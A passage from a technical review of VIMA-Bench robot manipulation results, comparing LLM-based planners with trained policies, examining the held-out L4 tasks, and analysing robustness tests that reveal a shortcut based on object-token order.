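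Huang and colleagues tested six tasks at L1, with 150 instances of each:

| Task | VIMA, 20M | Instruct2Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1, put object in container | 100 | 91.3 |
| 2, find objects by texture | 100 | 81.4 |
| 3, rotate | 100 | 98.2 |
| 4, match a picture | 99.5 | 78.5 |
| 5, match and restore | 59.5 | 72.0 |
| 17, containers and back | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| Average | 84.4 | 84.4 |

The averages are equal, but Instruct2Act gains on the two memory tasks what it loses on the other four.

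Most of its failures seem to come from vision. Without clean-up of SAM's outlines, its average over L1 to L3 was 51.0%. Filling holes, discarding outlines of implausible size and removing duplicates raised the average to 83.0%, and filtering out shadows brought it to 84.1%. Replacing the largest version of CLIP with the smallest cut the average to 70.0%.

Huang and colleagues call the method entirely zero-shot, meaning that it gets no examples of the task. That is accurate for SAM and CLIP, which they did not train further, but not for the language model. Its prompt contains five worked examples, which are complete solutions to tasks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 17. The only other task tested, task 4, is the first half of task 5. The language model therefore mostly has to pick the example that applies and change the details.

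They did remove the examples for one simple instruction and printed three of the resulting programs. Two have a sensible sequence of steps. The third looks up the green container's position in a dictionary of the table's limits, where it would find nothing. They report no success rates without the examples, so it's unclear how much the examples contribute.

### Coordinates in words, and a team of agents

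In *Natural Language as Policies* (Mikami, Melnik and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 outputs the coordinates of each move instead of a program. It receives a text description of the scene, including each object's shape, texture and centre coordinates, and reasons in ordinary sentences before giving the moves. The prompt also contains one hand-written solution to the same task. On 12 tasks at L1, with at least 30 attempts each, the system averaged 59%, compared with 32% when the example omitted the reasoning.

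The system has a big advantage in never having to find anything in an image itself. In *Wonderful Team*, Wang, Shen and Stadie (2024) rebuilt it with GPT-4o, which also had to locate the objects. That version barely succeeded even on one-step tasks.

Wang and colleagues' own planner also uses GPT-4o to locate objects, but checks its answers. In a test on a simple scene, only 33% of GPT-4o's coordinates landed on the target disc, although 89% fell within three times its radius. GPT-4o was much better at judging a box drawn around the disc, correctly classifying 97 of 100 boxes as good, slightly off or wrong. They therefore split the work between several copies of the model, which they call agents. A supervisor writes a plan and a verifier criticises it. One agent proposes a box around each object, another adjusts it and a third checks the result, while a memory agent records what the others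 find.

Wang and colleagues ran each of the 17 tasks ten times, with one attempt per run and no feedback during execution. Their headline comparison uses nine of the 13 training tasks, on which the planner averages 93.3%. It averages 50% on the other four (tasks 4, 5, 9 and 11), which brings the average for all 13 down to 80.0%. They disclose the omissions and give the full scores in an appendix. They argue that the video frames in task 11, for example, don't determine a single correct sequence of moves unless the prompt explains how to read them. The planner scored zero on that task. VIMA learned from demonstrations how to read the frames, so leaving the task out hides a real advantage of training on the benchmark.

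Scores from ten runs are also imprecise, since nine successes are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. The largest drops when agents were removed are still convincing. Without the verifier, success on the sweeping task (task 12) fell from 90% to 10%, because the supervisor often failed to work out where to stop sweeping or how many objects to move. With the supervisor alone, success on task 17 fell from 90% to zero. Task 1 fell from 100% to 70% in the same test, which could easily be chance.

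### Confusion between similar objects

*Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* keeps Instruct2Act's program-writing but replaces CLIP with GPT-4o. SAM outlines the objects, and GPT-4o picks the one that matches the prompt's picture. The researchers checked this system's failures by hand and traced them to bad outlines, wrong matches or faulty code. On task 17, wrong matches caused about 60% of the failures. In many of those, GPT-4o had chosen the second-best match, like the yellow block in the example above.

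The remedy, CAICL, prompts GPT-4o twice instead of once. GPT-4o first identifies the objects most easily confused with the target and describes the details that tell them apart, such as small differences in texture or shape. It then uses that description to choose the best match and gives its reasons.

The table shows averages over 12 of the 13 training tasks, leaving out task 12. These averages are calculated from the paper's per-task scores because several of its printed averages don't match those scores.

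| How the system matches objects | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.7 | 77.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o, one question | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, two questions (CAICL) | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

The second question adds about 4.5 points at every level. On task 17 at L1, it reduces the failure rate from 15.9% to 7.8%. If wrong matches caused 60% of the original failures, they accounted for about 9.5 points of the failure rate, and the method removes 8.1 of those points. That fits the researchers' diagnosis well, but they don't report the number of test episodes, so readers can't calculate margins of error.

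The gain from replacing CLIP is less certain. The CLIP scores at L1 exactly match the 2023 results of Huang and colleagues on all six tasks they tested, so the row looks copied from those results. Other differences between the two systems may therefore account for part of the gain.

CAICL also depends on a strong vision-language model. The researchers tested it with four models on Instruct2Act's six tasks, averaging scores over L1 to L3. GPT-4o scored 91.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.5%, while Qwen2-VL, an open model with about 70 billion parameters, scored 82.0% and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 76.2%. Both open models scored below the 84.1% that Huang and colleagues got with CLIP, so using a vision-language model does not always improve matching.

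At L1, CAICL leads the 200M VIMA by 4.9 points on the same 12 tasks. CAICL does better on tasks 5, 9, 11, 16 and 17, and VIMA does better on the other seven. The paper claims state-of-the-art performance, but its comparison leaves out MIDAS, which averages 98.2% on these tasks.

### MALLVi and its retries

*MALLVI* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani et al., 2026) also divides the work between agents, but its planner, MALLVi, checks the table after every move. It runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. One agent breaks the instruction into single moves, and another describes the scene and how the objects are arranged. Two detectors, GroundingDINO and OwlV2, find the objects, SAM helps choose where to grasp them, and a further agent sets the start and end of the move. The last agent, the Reflector, checks the result and, if the move failed, explains why and reactivates the agent responsible. After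 repeated failures, the system analyses the whole scene again, and if that doesn't help, it stops.

Taji and colleagues tested 12 tasks in four groups, with 100 repetitions:

| Version | Simple manipulation | Novel concepts | Visual reasoning | Visual goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALLVi | 100 | 95 | 90 | 73 |
| Without the Reflector | 100 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Qwen 7B models | 85 | 50 | 30 | 62 |
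| Llama 8B and 11B models | 80 | 50 | 27 | 59 |
| Qwen 3B models | 70 | 54 | 10 | 46 |

The perfect score is on tasks 1 to 3, which VIMA had already saturated in 2022. The groups also differ from the benchmark's own, since task 11 counts as visual reasoning here, and two of the 12 tasks are held-out ones. The selection leaves out both sweeping tasks as well as tasks 9, 10 and 17. (A second table in the paper lists 95% for visual reasoning, but the scores for the individual tasks average 90%.)

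Removing the Reflector lowers success rates most on the harder groups. The feedback may improve the planner's reasoning, but repeated attempts alone could have a similar effect. Suppose a task takes two moves and each succeeds 55% of the time, so both succeed in about 30% of episodes. If the planner always notices a failed move and can try each move up to four times, each succeeds with probability $1 - 0.45^4 \approx 0.96$, and both succeed 92% of the time. That would be enough to explain the rise from 30% to 90%. Testing a version that retries failed moves without the Reflector's explanations would help separate the two effects.

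A planner that can retry has an advantage over planners that get one attempt, such as Wonderful Team. Retries are still a legitimate part of a robot system, and VIMA can also correct a mistake when the step limit allows it.

Taji and colleagues also report a version with a single agent, which scores 25%, 10%, 15% and 10% on the four groups. The single-agent row of their real-robot results begins with the same four numbers in the same order. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so the comparison is weak evidence.

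### The same ten tasks

Results for all these planners cover tasks 1 to 7, 11, 15 and 16, if one uses the longer list of Instruct2Act scores that Mikami and colleagues give. Averaging over only those tasks removes the effect of task selection.

| System | Pretrained model | Worked solutions in the prompt | Source of object positions | Retries failed moves | Episodes per task | Average on the ten tasks |
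|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Language as Policies | GPT-3.5 | One, from the same task | Supplied as text | No | 30 or more | 62.9 |
| Instruct2Act | text-davinci-003 | Five | SAM and CLIP | No | 150 on six tasks | 80.5 |
| Wonderful Team | GPT-4o | None | GPT-4o | No | 10 | 81.0 |
| CAICL | GPT-4o | Follows Instruct2Act | SAM and GPT-4o | None described | Not given | 88.4 |
| MALLVi | GPT-4.1-mini | Described as zero-shot | GroundingDINO, OwlV2 and SAM | Yes | 100 | 90.6 |

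On these tasks at L1, the published 200M VIMA averages 90.7% and MIDAS averages 98.2%. MALLVi matches VIMA, and every planner scores well below MIDAS. Part of that gap is due to vision, because MIDAS had exact object outlines from the simulator, while most of the planners had to find the objects in an image.

The published comparisons are more favorable, mainly because each paper picks its own tasks. Instruct2Act's six are a common choice. *Evolvable Embodied Agent for Robotic Manipulation via Long Short-Term Reflection and Optimization* (2026), which presents another planner with no training of its own, also uses six tasks and compares itself with the 20M VIMA. Using only a few tasks can change the baseline's score considerably. At L1, the 20M VIMA scores 84.4% on Instruct2Act's six tasks and 77.1% on all 13.

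Copying baselines between papers has also led to an omission. MALLVi's comparison leaves Wonderful Team's visual-goals score blank, although Wang and colleagues report 80% on task 4 and 70% on task 5. Those scores average 75%, slightly above MALLVi's 73%.

Hand-written functions are harder to account for. Instruct2Act has one that matches the objects on the table to those in a goal picture, another that clears distractors and a third that carries out a whole rearrangement. Together they carry out nearly all of task 4, so the score on that task is a weak measure of the language model's ability to plan. Wonderful Team's agents have to work out the same steps themselves.

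### What "novel" means for a model trained elsewhere

L1, L2 and L3 measure how far a test is from VIMA's training data. GPT-4o didn't learn from those demonstrations, so the distinction between familiar and new objects doesn't apply to it. Its training data may have included the benchmark's public code and textures, but that release contains the objects for every level.

Mikami and colleagues drew this conclusion and skipped L2 and L3, which they wrote "hold limited significance" for a method without a training set. Other teams present flat scores across the levels as evidence of strong generalization. CAICL's average falls by only 0.6 points from L1 to L3, but it had no advantage at L1 to begin with. For a planner, the three levels are better understood as three samples of objects.

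The planners' scores also help show whether the objects at L3 are harder in themselves. On task 16, MIDAS and the 200M VIMA both drop below 50% when the objects are new, while CAICL scores 82.4% at L1 and 81.6% at L3. The new objects are therefore probably no harder to find or tell apart, and the drop reflects what the policies learned from their demonstrations. Task 16 at L3 is also a rare case where a planner clearly beats the best trained policy. A program can tell which object was north of another by comparing coordinates, whatever the objects look like.

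On Task 11, by contrast, VIMA does better at L3 than at L1, perhaps because the new textures are easier to distinguish. But CAICL scores almost the same at both levels (83.3% at L1 and 83.2% at L3), so the new textures may not be easier for every kind of vision system.

Planners do depend on VIMA-Bench through their developers' choices. Huang and colleagues wrote their worked examples and functions with its tasks in mind, and they clean up outlines to deal with problems they saw in its images. For such a system, a new task is one that no worked example or function covers, and an unfamiliar texture is a fairly minor change. Removing the worked example for each task being tested would measure this dependence directly.

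Newer planner benchmarks provide less help. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), general-purpose models receive camera images, geometric calculations and limited arm movements, but must find the objects and write the control code themselves. Success rates range from 2.7% to 73.3%. The benchmark also records partial progress, which VIMA-Bench does not score.

The VIMA-Bench planners also use models that are now old. *MotorMind* (2026) tests a planner on a different simulated benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, and reports an average of 83.3% with GPT-6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model. With its default model, the planner scores 66.7% on the standard tasks and 53.8% on altered ones. Most of the remaining errors come from locating objects inaccurately or declaring a task finished too early. The second kind of error would also weaken a retry loop like MALLVi's, since the planner only tries again if it detects a failed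 move.

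## The four held-out tasks

In Jiang and colleagues' results, the 200M VIMA averages 48.6% on L4 because it nearly always passes two of the held-out tasks and never passes the other two. The table lists each held-out task with the most similar training tasks and their L1 scores.

| Held-out task | Closest training task | What changes | VIMA on the training task | VIMA on the held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
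| 8, new adjective and nouns | 6 and 7 | Two known kinds of definition share one prompt | 100 and 100 | 100 |
| 14, same texture | 15, same outline | The property to match | 97.0 | 94.5 |
| 13, sweep without touching a line | 12, sweep without exceeding it | The rule about the line | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| 10, follow a motion | 11, stack in order | One object moves freely, and nothing is stacked | 77.0 | 0.0 |

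Mikami and colleagues divide the tasks the same way. They regard tasks 10 and 13 as the important tests of novelty because both involve words and concepts found nowhere else in the benchmark. They consider tasks 8 and 14 close to tasks in the other levels.

### The two tasks VIMA passes

A task 8 prompt might define "dax" with a picture of a block and "wug" with a picture of a bowl, show what "blicker" means, and include the instruction to put the blicker dax into the wug. VIMA is trained on prompts that define new nouns and on prompts that define new adjectives, but never on prompts that define both.

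Training on tasks 6 and 7 doesn't guarantee success on task 8, which combines them. The 2M VIMA passes every episode of tasks 6 and 7 at L1 but only 6.5% of task 8, while the 4M version passes 97%. The larger network uses vectors of the same length and only adds a second round of attention to the prompt, which could help if the policy has to work out the noun before it can apply the adjective. But one training run at each size is weak evidence for this explanation.

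Task 8 may also be easier than it looks, because a policy can probably ignore the nouns, as it can in task 7, and treat the prompt as a longer version of task 6.

Task 14 changes one word of task 15, from "profile" to "texture". A policy that kept sorting by outline would often pick the wrong objects, so VIMA's 94.5% is good evidence that it doesn't do this, though, as in task 1, wrong objects in the container don't count against a policy. Many training tasks involve finding objects by texture, so the behaviour itself is not new.

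| Policy | Task 8 | Task 10 | Task 13 | Task 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIMA, 2M | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 25.7 |
| VIMA, 4M | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| VIMA, 9M | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 47.1 |
| VIMA, 20M | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 48.8 |
| VIMA, 43M | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 49.0 |
| VIMA, 92M | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 49.6 |
| VIMA, 200M | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 48.6 |
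| VIMA-Gato, 200M | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 16.8 |
| VIMA-Flamingo, 200M | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 12.1 |
| VIMA-GPT, 200M | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 12.1 |

All of VIMA's lead over the other designs on L4 therefore comes from the two tasks that most resemble its training tasks. These two tasks are difficult for the other designs. VIMA-Gato's success rate is 83.5% on task 15 at L1 but only 37% on task 14. On task 8, the three other designs score between 17% and 30.5% at every model size, close to the 25% expected from guessing between two options twice, perhaps once for the object and once for the container.

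### The two tasks VIMA never passes

Task 13 also changes a single word of a training prompt, from "exceeding" to "touching". Jiang and colleagues tested 28 policies on it (four designs at seven sizes), and each scored 0.0% over 200 episodes.

The word "texture" in task 14 requires something the policy already does in other tasks, but "touching" requires a kind of sweep that no demonstration teaches. Every sweeping prompt in the training data contains "exceeding", so behavioural cloning gives the policy no reason to connect that word with the path of the spatula. VIMA most likely sweeps as it would in task 12 and hits the line, but this is a guess, because Jiang and colleagues don't analyse the failed episodes.

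Task 10 is harder to classify because following the frames amounts to matching several goal pictures one after another. The 200M VIMA passes every episode of task 4, where it matches a single picture, and 77% of episodes of task 11, where it follows frames in order. But task 10 also specifies its target with a separate picture, and the second object in the video has a different texture from the one on the table. The score of zero on task 10 doesn't show which of these differences causes the policy to fail.

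Parekh and colleagues interpret failure at L4 as an inability to combine known skills to solve a new task. That fits task 10 reasonably well. It doesn't fit task 13, because none of the training tasks teaches a policy to avoid contact with a line. And task 8, the one task built explicitly as a combination, is one that VIMA passes. (Even its passes depend partly on input details, since L4 scores fall when researchers shuffle the order of the objects.)

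### Is task 10 still new to MIDAS?

MIDAS averages 59.1% on L4, compared with 49.6% for the same team's copy of VIMA. The gain comes from task 10, where the score rises from zero to 41.0%. On the other three tasks combined, MIDAS scores slightly lower than the VIMA copy, with 97.5% on task 8, 1.0% on task 13 and 97.0% on task 14.

*Mastering Robot Manipulation with Multimodal Prompts through Pretraining and Multi-task Fine-tuning* begins every pretraining prompt with "Follow this motion:", which is task 10's template without the picture of the target. L4 requires new prompt templates, but after this pretraining, neither task 10's template nor its goal of reproducing a sequence of pictures is new.

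The team has a reasonable case that task 10 still tests something new. It used no demonstrations of task 10, and it argues that anyone can turn an existing recording into a motion-following exercise. The pretraining frames also come from the same episode that the policy has to reproduce, whereas in task 10 the policy has to pick out the target from its picture and apply the movement to a table that doesn't quite match the video.

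In a further experiment to test this argument, the team removed tasks 9 and 11 from the training data and tested on them together with task 10. It also rewrote the prompts of tasks 9 and 11 to resemble the pretraining prompt.

| Training | Task 9, twist | Task 10, follow a motion | Task 11, stack in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Pretraining only | 8.0 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
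| Both | 10.0 | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| Both, with text replacing some object pictures | 26.5 | 74.0 | 8.0 |

Pretraining alone gives only 2.0% on task 10, so the near-identical wording isn't enough. The policy also needs training on the ordinary tasks, which teaches it to link a picture or a description to an object on the table. Task 11 is stronger evidence that wording isn't enough, because its score never rises above 16.5% even though its rewritten prompt has exactly the pretraining form.

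This experiment also gives the best available estimate of how much holding a task out lowers success. MIDAS scores 100% on tasks 9 and 11 at L1 when they are in the training data, but its best scores are 26.5% and 16.5%, respectively, when they are held out. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team also changed the prompts and parts of the training, but it's hard to attribute a drop of more than 70 points on each task to those changes.

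The team then wrote four more tasks that use task 10's exact template but require longer movements, such as moving an object and then rotating it. MIDAS, trained on the full dataset, scored 13.5%, 14.5%, 22.0% and 10.0% on them, while VIMA scored almost zero. So the pretraining teaches some motion following, but not a general ability to copy any motion shown in a video.

On balance, task 10 is no longer unseen for MIDAS in the way L4 tasks are meant to be. Its 41% measures how well MIDAS transfers a practised skill to a slightly different scene, and its lead over VIMA's zero is mostly due to that practice.

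### An unstable score

The 41% also depends heavily on the training run. These are MIDAS's scores at each size, all with pretraining:

| Parameters | Task 8 | Task 10 | Task 13 | Task 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2M | 47.5 | 35.5 | 0.5 | 97.5 | 45.2 |
| 4M | 96.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 47.2 |
| 9M | 99.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 98.0 | 53.4 |
| 20M | 97.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 53.6 |
| 43M | 95.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 49.4 |
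| 92M | 97.5 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 97.0 | 59.1 |

The 35-point gap on task 10 between the 2M and 4M models is about ten times its standard error, so the choice of test episodes can't explain it. Model size is also an unlikely cause, since the smallest network has the second-highest score. Nor does the score rise steadily with the amount of data. The 92M model scores 39.0% with a tenth of the demonstrations, 12.5% with half and 41.0% with all of them.

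Ordinary training includes no examples of task 10, so nothing in that stage reinforces what the policy learned about following motions during pretraining. Whether the skill survives may depend largely on chance, which training several copies of the policy at one size would test. At 43M, the L4 average is the same with and without pretraining, so an experiment at that size alone would have shown no improvement.

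A variant with a separate encoder and decoder has the paper's highest score on task 10, 85.5%, which brings its L4 average to 69.8%. It scores only 19.5% on task 9 at L1. The team suspects that it relies on the objects' bounding boxes and misses details such as rotation. If so, positions alone are enough for most of task 10, and the task's movements are simpler than "follow this motion" suggests.

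### Planners on tasks 10 and 13

Being held out means little for a planner, but planners' scores do help show whether the tasks are possible.

| System | Task 10 | Task 13 | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct2Act, as listed by Mikami and colleagues | 35 | 0 | Not given |
| Natural Language as Policies, GPT-3.5 | 12 | 3 | 30 or more |
| Natural Language as Policies, GPT-4 | 90 | – | 10 |
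| Wonderful Team, GPT-4o | 10 | 40 | 10 |

Wang and colleagues report the 40% on task 13, the best published result by a wide margin. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, but they show that the task can be done. The trained policies therefore scored zero because of what they learned, not because the success condition is impossible to meet.

For each held-out task, Mikami and colleagues gave the language model a worked solution to a related training task. The model almost always failed task 13, even with a solution to task 12 as its example. For task 10, the example came from task 5 (rearrange and restore), and GPT-4 usually succeeded while GPT-3.5 rarely did. Both models received the object positions as text, whereas Wonderful Team had to find them in the image, which may partly explain its low score on task 10.

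### Papers that leave L4 out

Many later papers skip some or all of these tasks, and their reasons vary in quality:

- Huang and colleagues write that they used the first three levels for Instruct2Act and give no reason. Mikami and colleagues nevertheless list scores for it on three of the four held-out tasks.
- *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* calls L4 "not applicable to many tasks". L4 does cover only four tasks, but that doesn't prevent anyone from running them. The paper also lists task 12 as absent from L1 to L3, when in fact only L3 lacks it.
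- Li and colleagues left L4 out of the LLaRA results because of the missing spatula rotations in the sweeping demonstrations. This is the most specific reason, though it has no obvious bearing on tasks 8, 10 and 14, which use the suction cup.
- Taji and colleagues chose four of the six task families as "suitable for our pipeline". Their selection includes tasks 8 and 14 but neither of the difficult ones.
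- Mikami and colleagues dropped task 8, citing a limitation of their approach. They mention elsewhere that their system has trouble describing how dark an object is, which some of the invented adjectives require.

Wang and colleagues ran all four tasks but left them out of their main comparison. Choices like this have left tasks 10 and 13, where nearly every method has room to improve, with the fewest published results.

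### What four tasks can support

The result for each task is reliable. A policy that fails all 200 episodes of task 13 very probably has a true success rate below 1.5%. The averages are also precise in the narrow sense that retesting the same trained network on the same four tasks would usually change its L4 average by no more than a percentage point or two.

L4 is meant to measure how well a policy handles new tasks in general, and for that purpose the sample size is four. If the four tasks were a random sample of all the tasks one could build on this table, and VIMA passed two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such tasks it could pass would run from about 7% to 93%. But Jiang and colleagues chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random, and the average depends on how many close variants they included. VIMA would average about 66% with two more tasks like task 8,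 but about 32% with two more like task 13.

Comparisons between policies are just as fragile. MIDAS's lead over VIMA depends on one task, on which MIDAS's score ranges from 0.5% to 41% across sizes.

A better test would be to hold out each of the 17 tasks in turn and train a policy on the other 16. Parekh and colleagues' runs took ten hours each, so 17 runs would take about a week.

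## Tests with scrambled, missing or reordered inputs

Jiang and colleagues tested their 200M VIMA on prompts with randomly chosen words replaced by an unknown-word marker and, separately, on prompts with words swapped at random. They note that swapping words could completely change the meaning of the task. The table also includes their test with one extra distractor.

| Test | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
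|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5 | 81.5 | 78.7 | 48.6 |
| Words masked | 80.8 | 81.1 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Words swapped | 78.2 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 45.3 |
| One extra distractor | 78.5 | 78.6 | 72.9 | 47.8 |

Swapping words lowered the L1 score by 3.3 points, about as much as the extra distractor did. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as robustness and credit the T5 language model, which may well help with a missing word. But if swapping words changes the task, a policy that follows its instructions should fail the original one. The small drop could therefore equally mean that the policy barely uses the words. Jiang and colleagues don't report the share of words damaged or any scores by task, so their results can't show which interpretation is right.

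Parekh and colleagues ran many more tests on their four retrained designs, each of which pairs either object tokens or image patches with either cross-attention or concatenation. They expected a good policy to handle a reasonable rewording of the instruction and to fail when the instruction is nonsense.

### Rewording the prompts

Paraphrasing the prompt seems to have little effect on the average score of VIMA's design (object tokens with cross-attention). Trained on the original wording, it scores 79.3% on L1 with that wording and 78.6% with new wording. But two tasks change a lot. Task 5 rises from 8.5% to 57.0%, while task 11 falls from 91.5% to 60.5% when "Stack objects in this order" becomes "Move objects like this". Without task 5, the average falls from 85.2% to 80.4%. The other object-token policy, which uses concatenation, loses 7.7 points across all 13 tasks.

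Training on paraphrases raises the average score of VIMA's design on the original prompts from 79.3% to 82.7%. Parekh and colleagues conclude that varied instructions can help a policy learn what instructions mean rather than their surface form. But task 5 accounts for the whole gain, and the average over the other 12 tasks falls from 85.2% to 84.4%. Because the task 5 score varies so much from one training run to the next, this is weak evidence that paraphrases help.

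They also conclude that the patch policy with concatenation benefits most from varied instructions, because it scores 46.9% on L4 when trained and tested on paraphrases. That score looks like the result of a mix-up in the data. The same trained network scores only 19.8% on L4 with the original wording. Its scores by task on the paraphrases also closely match those of the object-token policy with concatenation, including 97.0% against 97.5% on task 8 and 42.5% against 45.5% on task 16. With the original wording, the patch policy scores 38.5% on task 8 and 98.0% on task 16.

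### Gibberish and masked prompts

The remaining tests start from the original prompts and use the policies trained on paraphrases. To make gibberish, Parekh and colleagues either replaced every letter with a random one and shuffled the words, or replaced every text token with a random token from T5's vocabulary. Both methods leave the pictures in place. The researchers also masked all the words, all the pictures, or the entire prompt.

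These are the L1 scores. Retries mean that the policy has up to ten actions in which to succeed.

| Prompt | Objects, cross-attention | Objects, concatenation | Patches, cross-attention | Patches, concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 82.7 | 80.4 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Random tokens | 56.7 | 56.7 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Random letters | 50.8 | 44.8 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| Words masked | 36.3 | 39.0 | 26.3 | 30.2 |
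| Pictures masked | 63.6 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| No instruction | 52.4 | 30.9 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Intact, no retries | 70.3 | 72.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| No instruction, no retries | 45.2 | 7.0 | 19.5 | 22.5 |

VIMA's design still succeeds in half of its L1 episodes when the words are replaced with random letters. That supports the second reading, but the scores by task show that it does use some of the words. On task 3, where only the text gives the angle, success falls from 99.5% to 9.5%, close to the 10% expected from choosing at random between two objects and five angles. On task 16, where the text gives a compass direction, success falls from 43.5% to 17.0%. On tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7, success stays at 95% or above.

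This also helps explain why swapping words hurts VIMA's performance only slightly. Swapping the words of "Rotate the [object] 120 degrees" leaves "120" in the prompt, so a policy that relies on a few keywords can still succeed. VIMA probably uses the words that matter without depending much on their order.

Some of the drop in scores comes from the unfamiliar form of the input rather than from lost information. VIMA's design does worse with the words masked (36.3%) than with no instruction (52.4%), although the masked prompt contains strictly more information. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the policies struggle with prompts that don't begin with words, since every training prompt does. Random letters also lengthen the prompt, from about 20 tokens to 50. On task 4, where a picture gives the goal, VIMA's design scores 73.5% with random tokens and 17.0% with random letters.

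Masking the pictures in the prompts lowers VIMA's average score from 82.7% to 63.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from tasks 4, 5 and 11, which show the whole table in a picture and where scores fall almost to zero. Scores hardly change on tasks whose prompts show single objects. A policy that needed the single-object pictures to find its target should have done much worse on those tasks, although retries could have hidden some wrong choices.

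The two patch policies' scores with masked pictures are probably not valid. On task 11, the cross-attention version scores 91.5% with the prompt's frames masked, but only 13.5% with no instruction. The prompt's text doesn't specify which block to move, so the policy must still have been getting the frames.

### What guessing would score

Parekh and colleagues report that all their policies beat random chance even with no instruction. They put chance at 0.125% per action. An action in their account has 14 numbers, of which 12 have 50 possible values and two have 100, and they calculate

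$$\frac{1}{50 \times 12 + 100 \times 2} = \frac{1}{800}.$$

This adds the options where it should multiply them. If a policy picks each number independently and at random, the chance of one exact action is

$$\frac{1}{50^{12} \times 100^{2}} \approx 4 \times 10^{-25}.$$

Neither figure is a useful baseline. A block can land in many spots in a bowl, so success doesn't require one exact action. More importantly, these policies have learned to grasp objects and put them in containers, so they can succeed quite often without identifying the object specified in the prompt.

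A better comparison is an imaginary agent that moves a random object into the container. On tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7, with one target and the default single distractor, this agent picks correctly half the time. If it may keep trying, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k,$$

which is 99.9% for ten attempts, since wrong objects in the container don't count against it. A high score with retries on these four tasks therefore says almost nothing about whether a policy understood the prompt, and the gibberish tests all allowed retries.

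Guessing without retries would score roughly 23% across all 13 tasks. This assumes 50% on tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7, 50% on task 12 for choosing the right kind of object to sweep, 33% on task 15 for leaving one distractor among three objects until last, 10% on task 3 and zero on the rest. With no instruction, the patch policies score 19.5% and 22.5%, close to the guessing baseline, while VIMA's design scores 45.2%, about twice as much.

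The gap is clearest on the four container tasks. In a cluttered version of the scenes, Parekh and colleagues raised the number of distractors to six in task 1 and three in tasks 2, 6 and 7. These are averages over the four tasks at L1, with no instruction and no retries:

| Policy | Usual scenes | Cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Random object into the container | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| Objects, cross-attention | 94.6 | 67.6 |
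| Objects, concatenation | 13.5 | 6.5 |
| Patches, cross-attention | 36.8 | 4.0 |
| Patches, concatenation | 49.4 | 6.3 |

With no prompt, VIMA's design picks the right object 69.0% of the time on task 1 with six distractors, while a random choice among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The camera images can't show which object is the target, so the policy must be getting that information some other way.

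(Task 12 gives away its answer differently. The spatula identifies the task, and an episode ends as soon as the right number of objects is inside, so a policy that sweeps in one target at a time doesn't need the quantity word. That still leaves the choice of what to sweep. The patch policies pass 79.5% and 63.0% of episodes with no instruction and no retries, well above 50%, which suggests another cue in the scenes that the paper doesn't identify.)

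### The order of the objects

The likeliest source is the list of object tokens itself, because the simulator's outlines arrive in a fixed order. In task 1, this is enough to solve the problem without a prompt:

1. The simulator lists the container first, the target second and any distractors after that.
2. The network receives the tokens in this order at every step, in training and in testing.
3. The demonstrator always moves the second object on the list to the first.
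4. Behavioural cloning rewards the network for predicting that move, and the position of a token on the list predicts it perfectly.

The network can use an object's position in the list as a shortcut, so it doesn't need to learn the harder method of comparing each object with the picture in the prompt. The shortcut also works for new combinations and new objects, because a heart with a zigzag pattern is still second on the list.

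Parekh and colleagues shuffled the tokens at every observation and left the prompt and the scene unchanged. The L1 score of VIMA's design fell from 82.7% to 40.9% with retries and from 70.3% to 24.9% without them.

On tasks 1, 2, 6 and 7, its average without retries fell from 98.4% to 21.4%. Suppose a policy always moves the second object on the list to the first. With three objects in random order, the chance that the container comes first and the target second is

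$$\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.7\%.$$

The policy does only slightly better than that, even though the prompt tells it exactly what to move and where.

On Task 11, which depends on telling blocks apart by texture, the policy scores 91.0% without retries after shuffling, compared with 92.0% before. So the network can identify objects by appearance when it has learned to. This is evidence against the explanation that shuffling simply confuses a network that has never seen it, as random letters seem to.

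Parekh and colleagues then trained new policies on shuffled tokens, so the cue was absent from the start of training. The table compares L1 to L4 scores with retries allowed.

| Policy | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, cross-attention, usual order | 82.7 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 48.0 |
| Same policy, shuffled only in testing | 40.9 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 11.8 |
| Objects, cross-attention, shuffled throughout | 59.7 | 42.1 | 38.1 | 14.4 |
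| Objects, concatenation, shuffled throughout | 70.6 | 49.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
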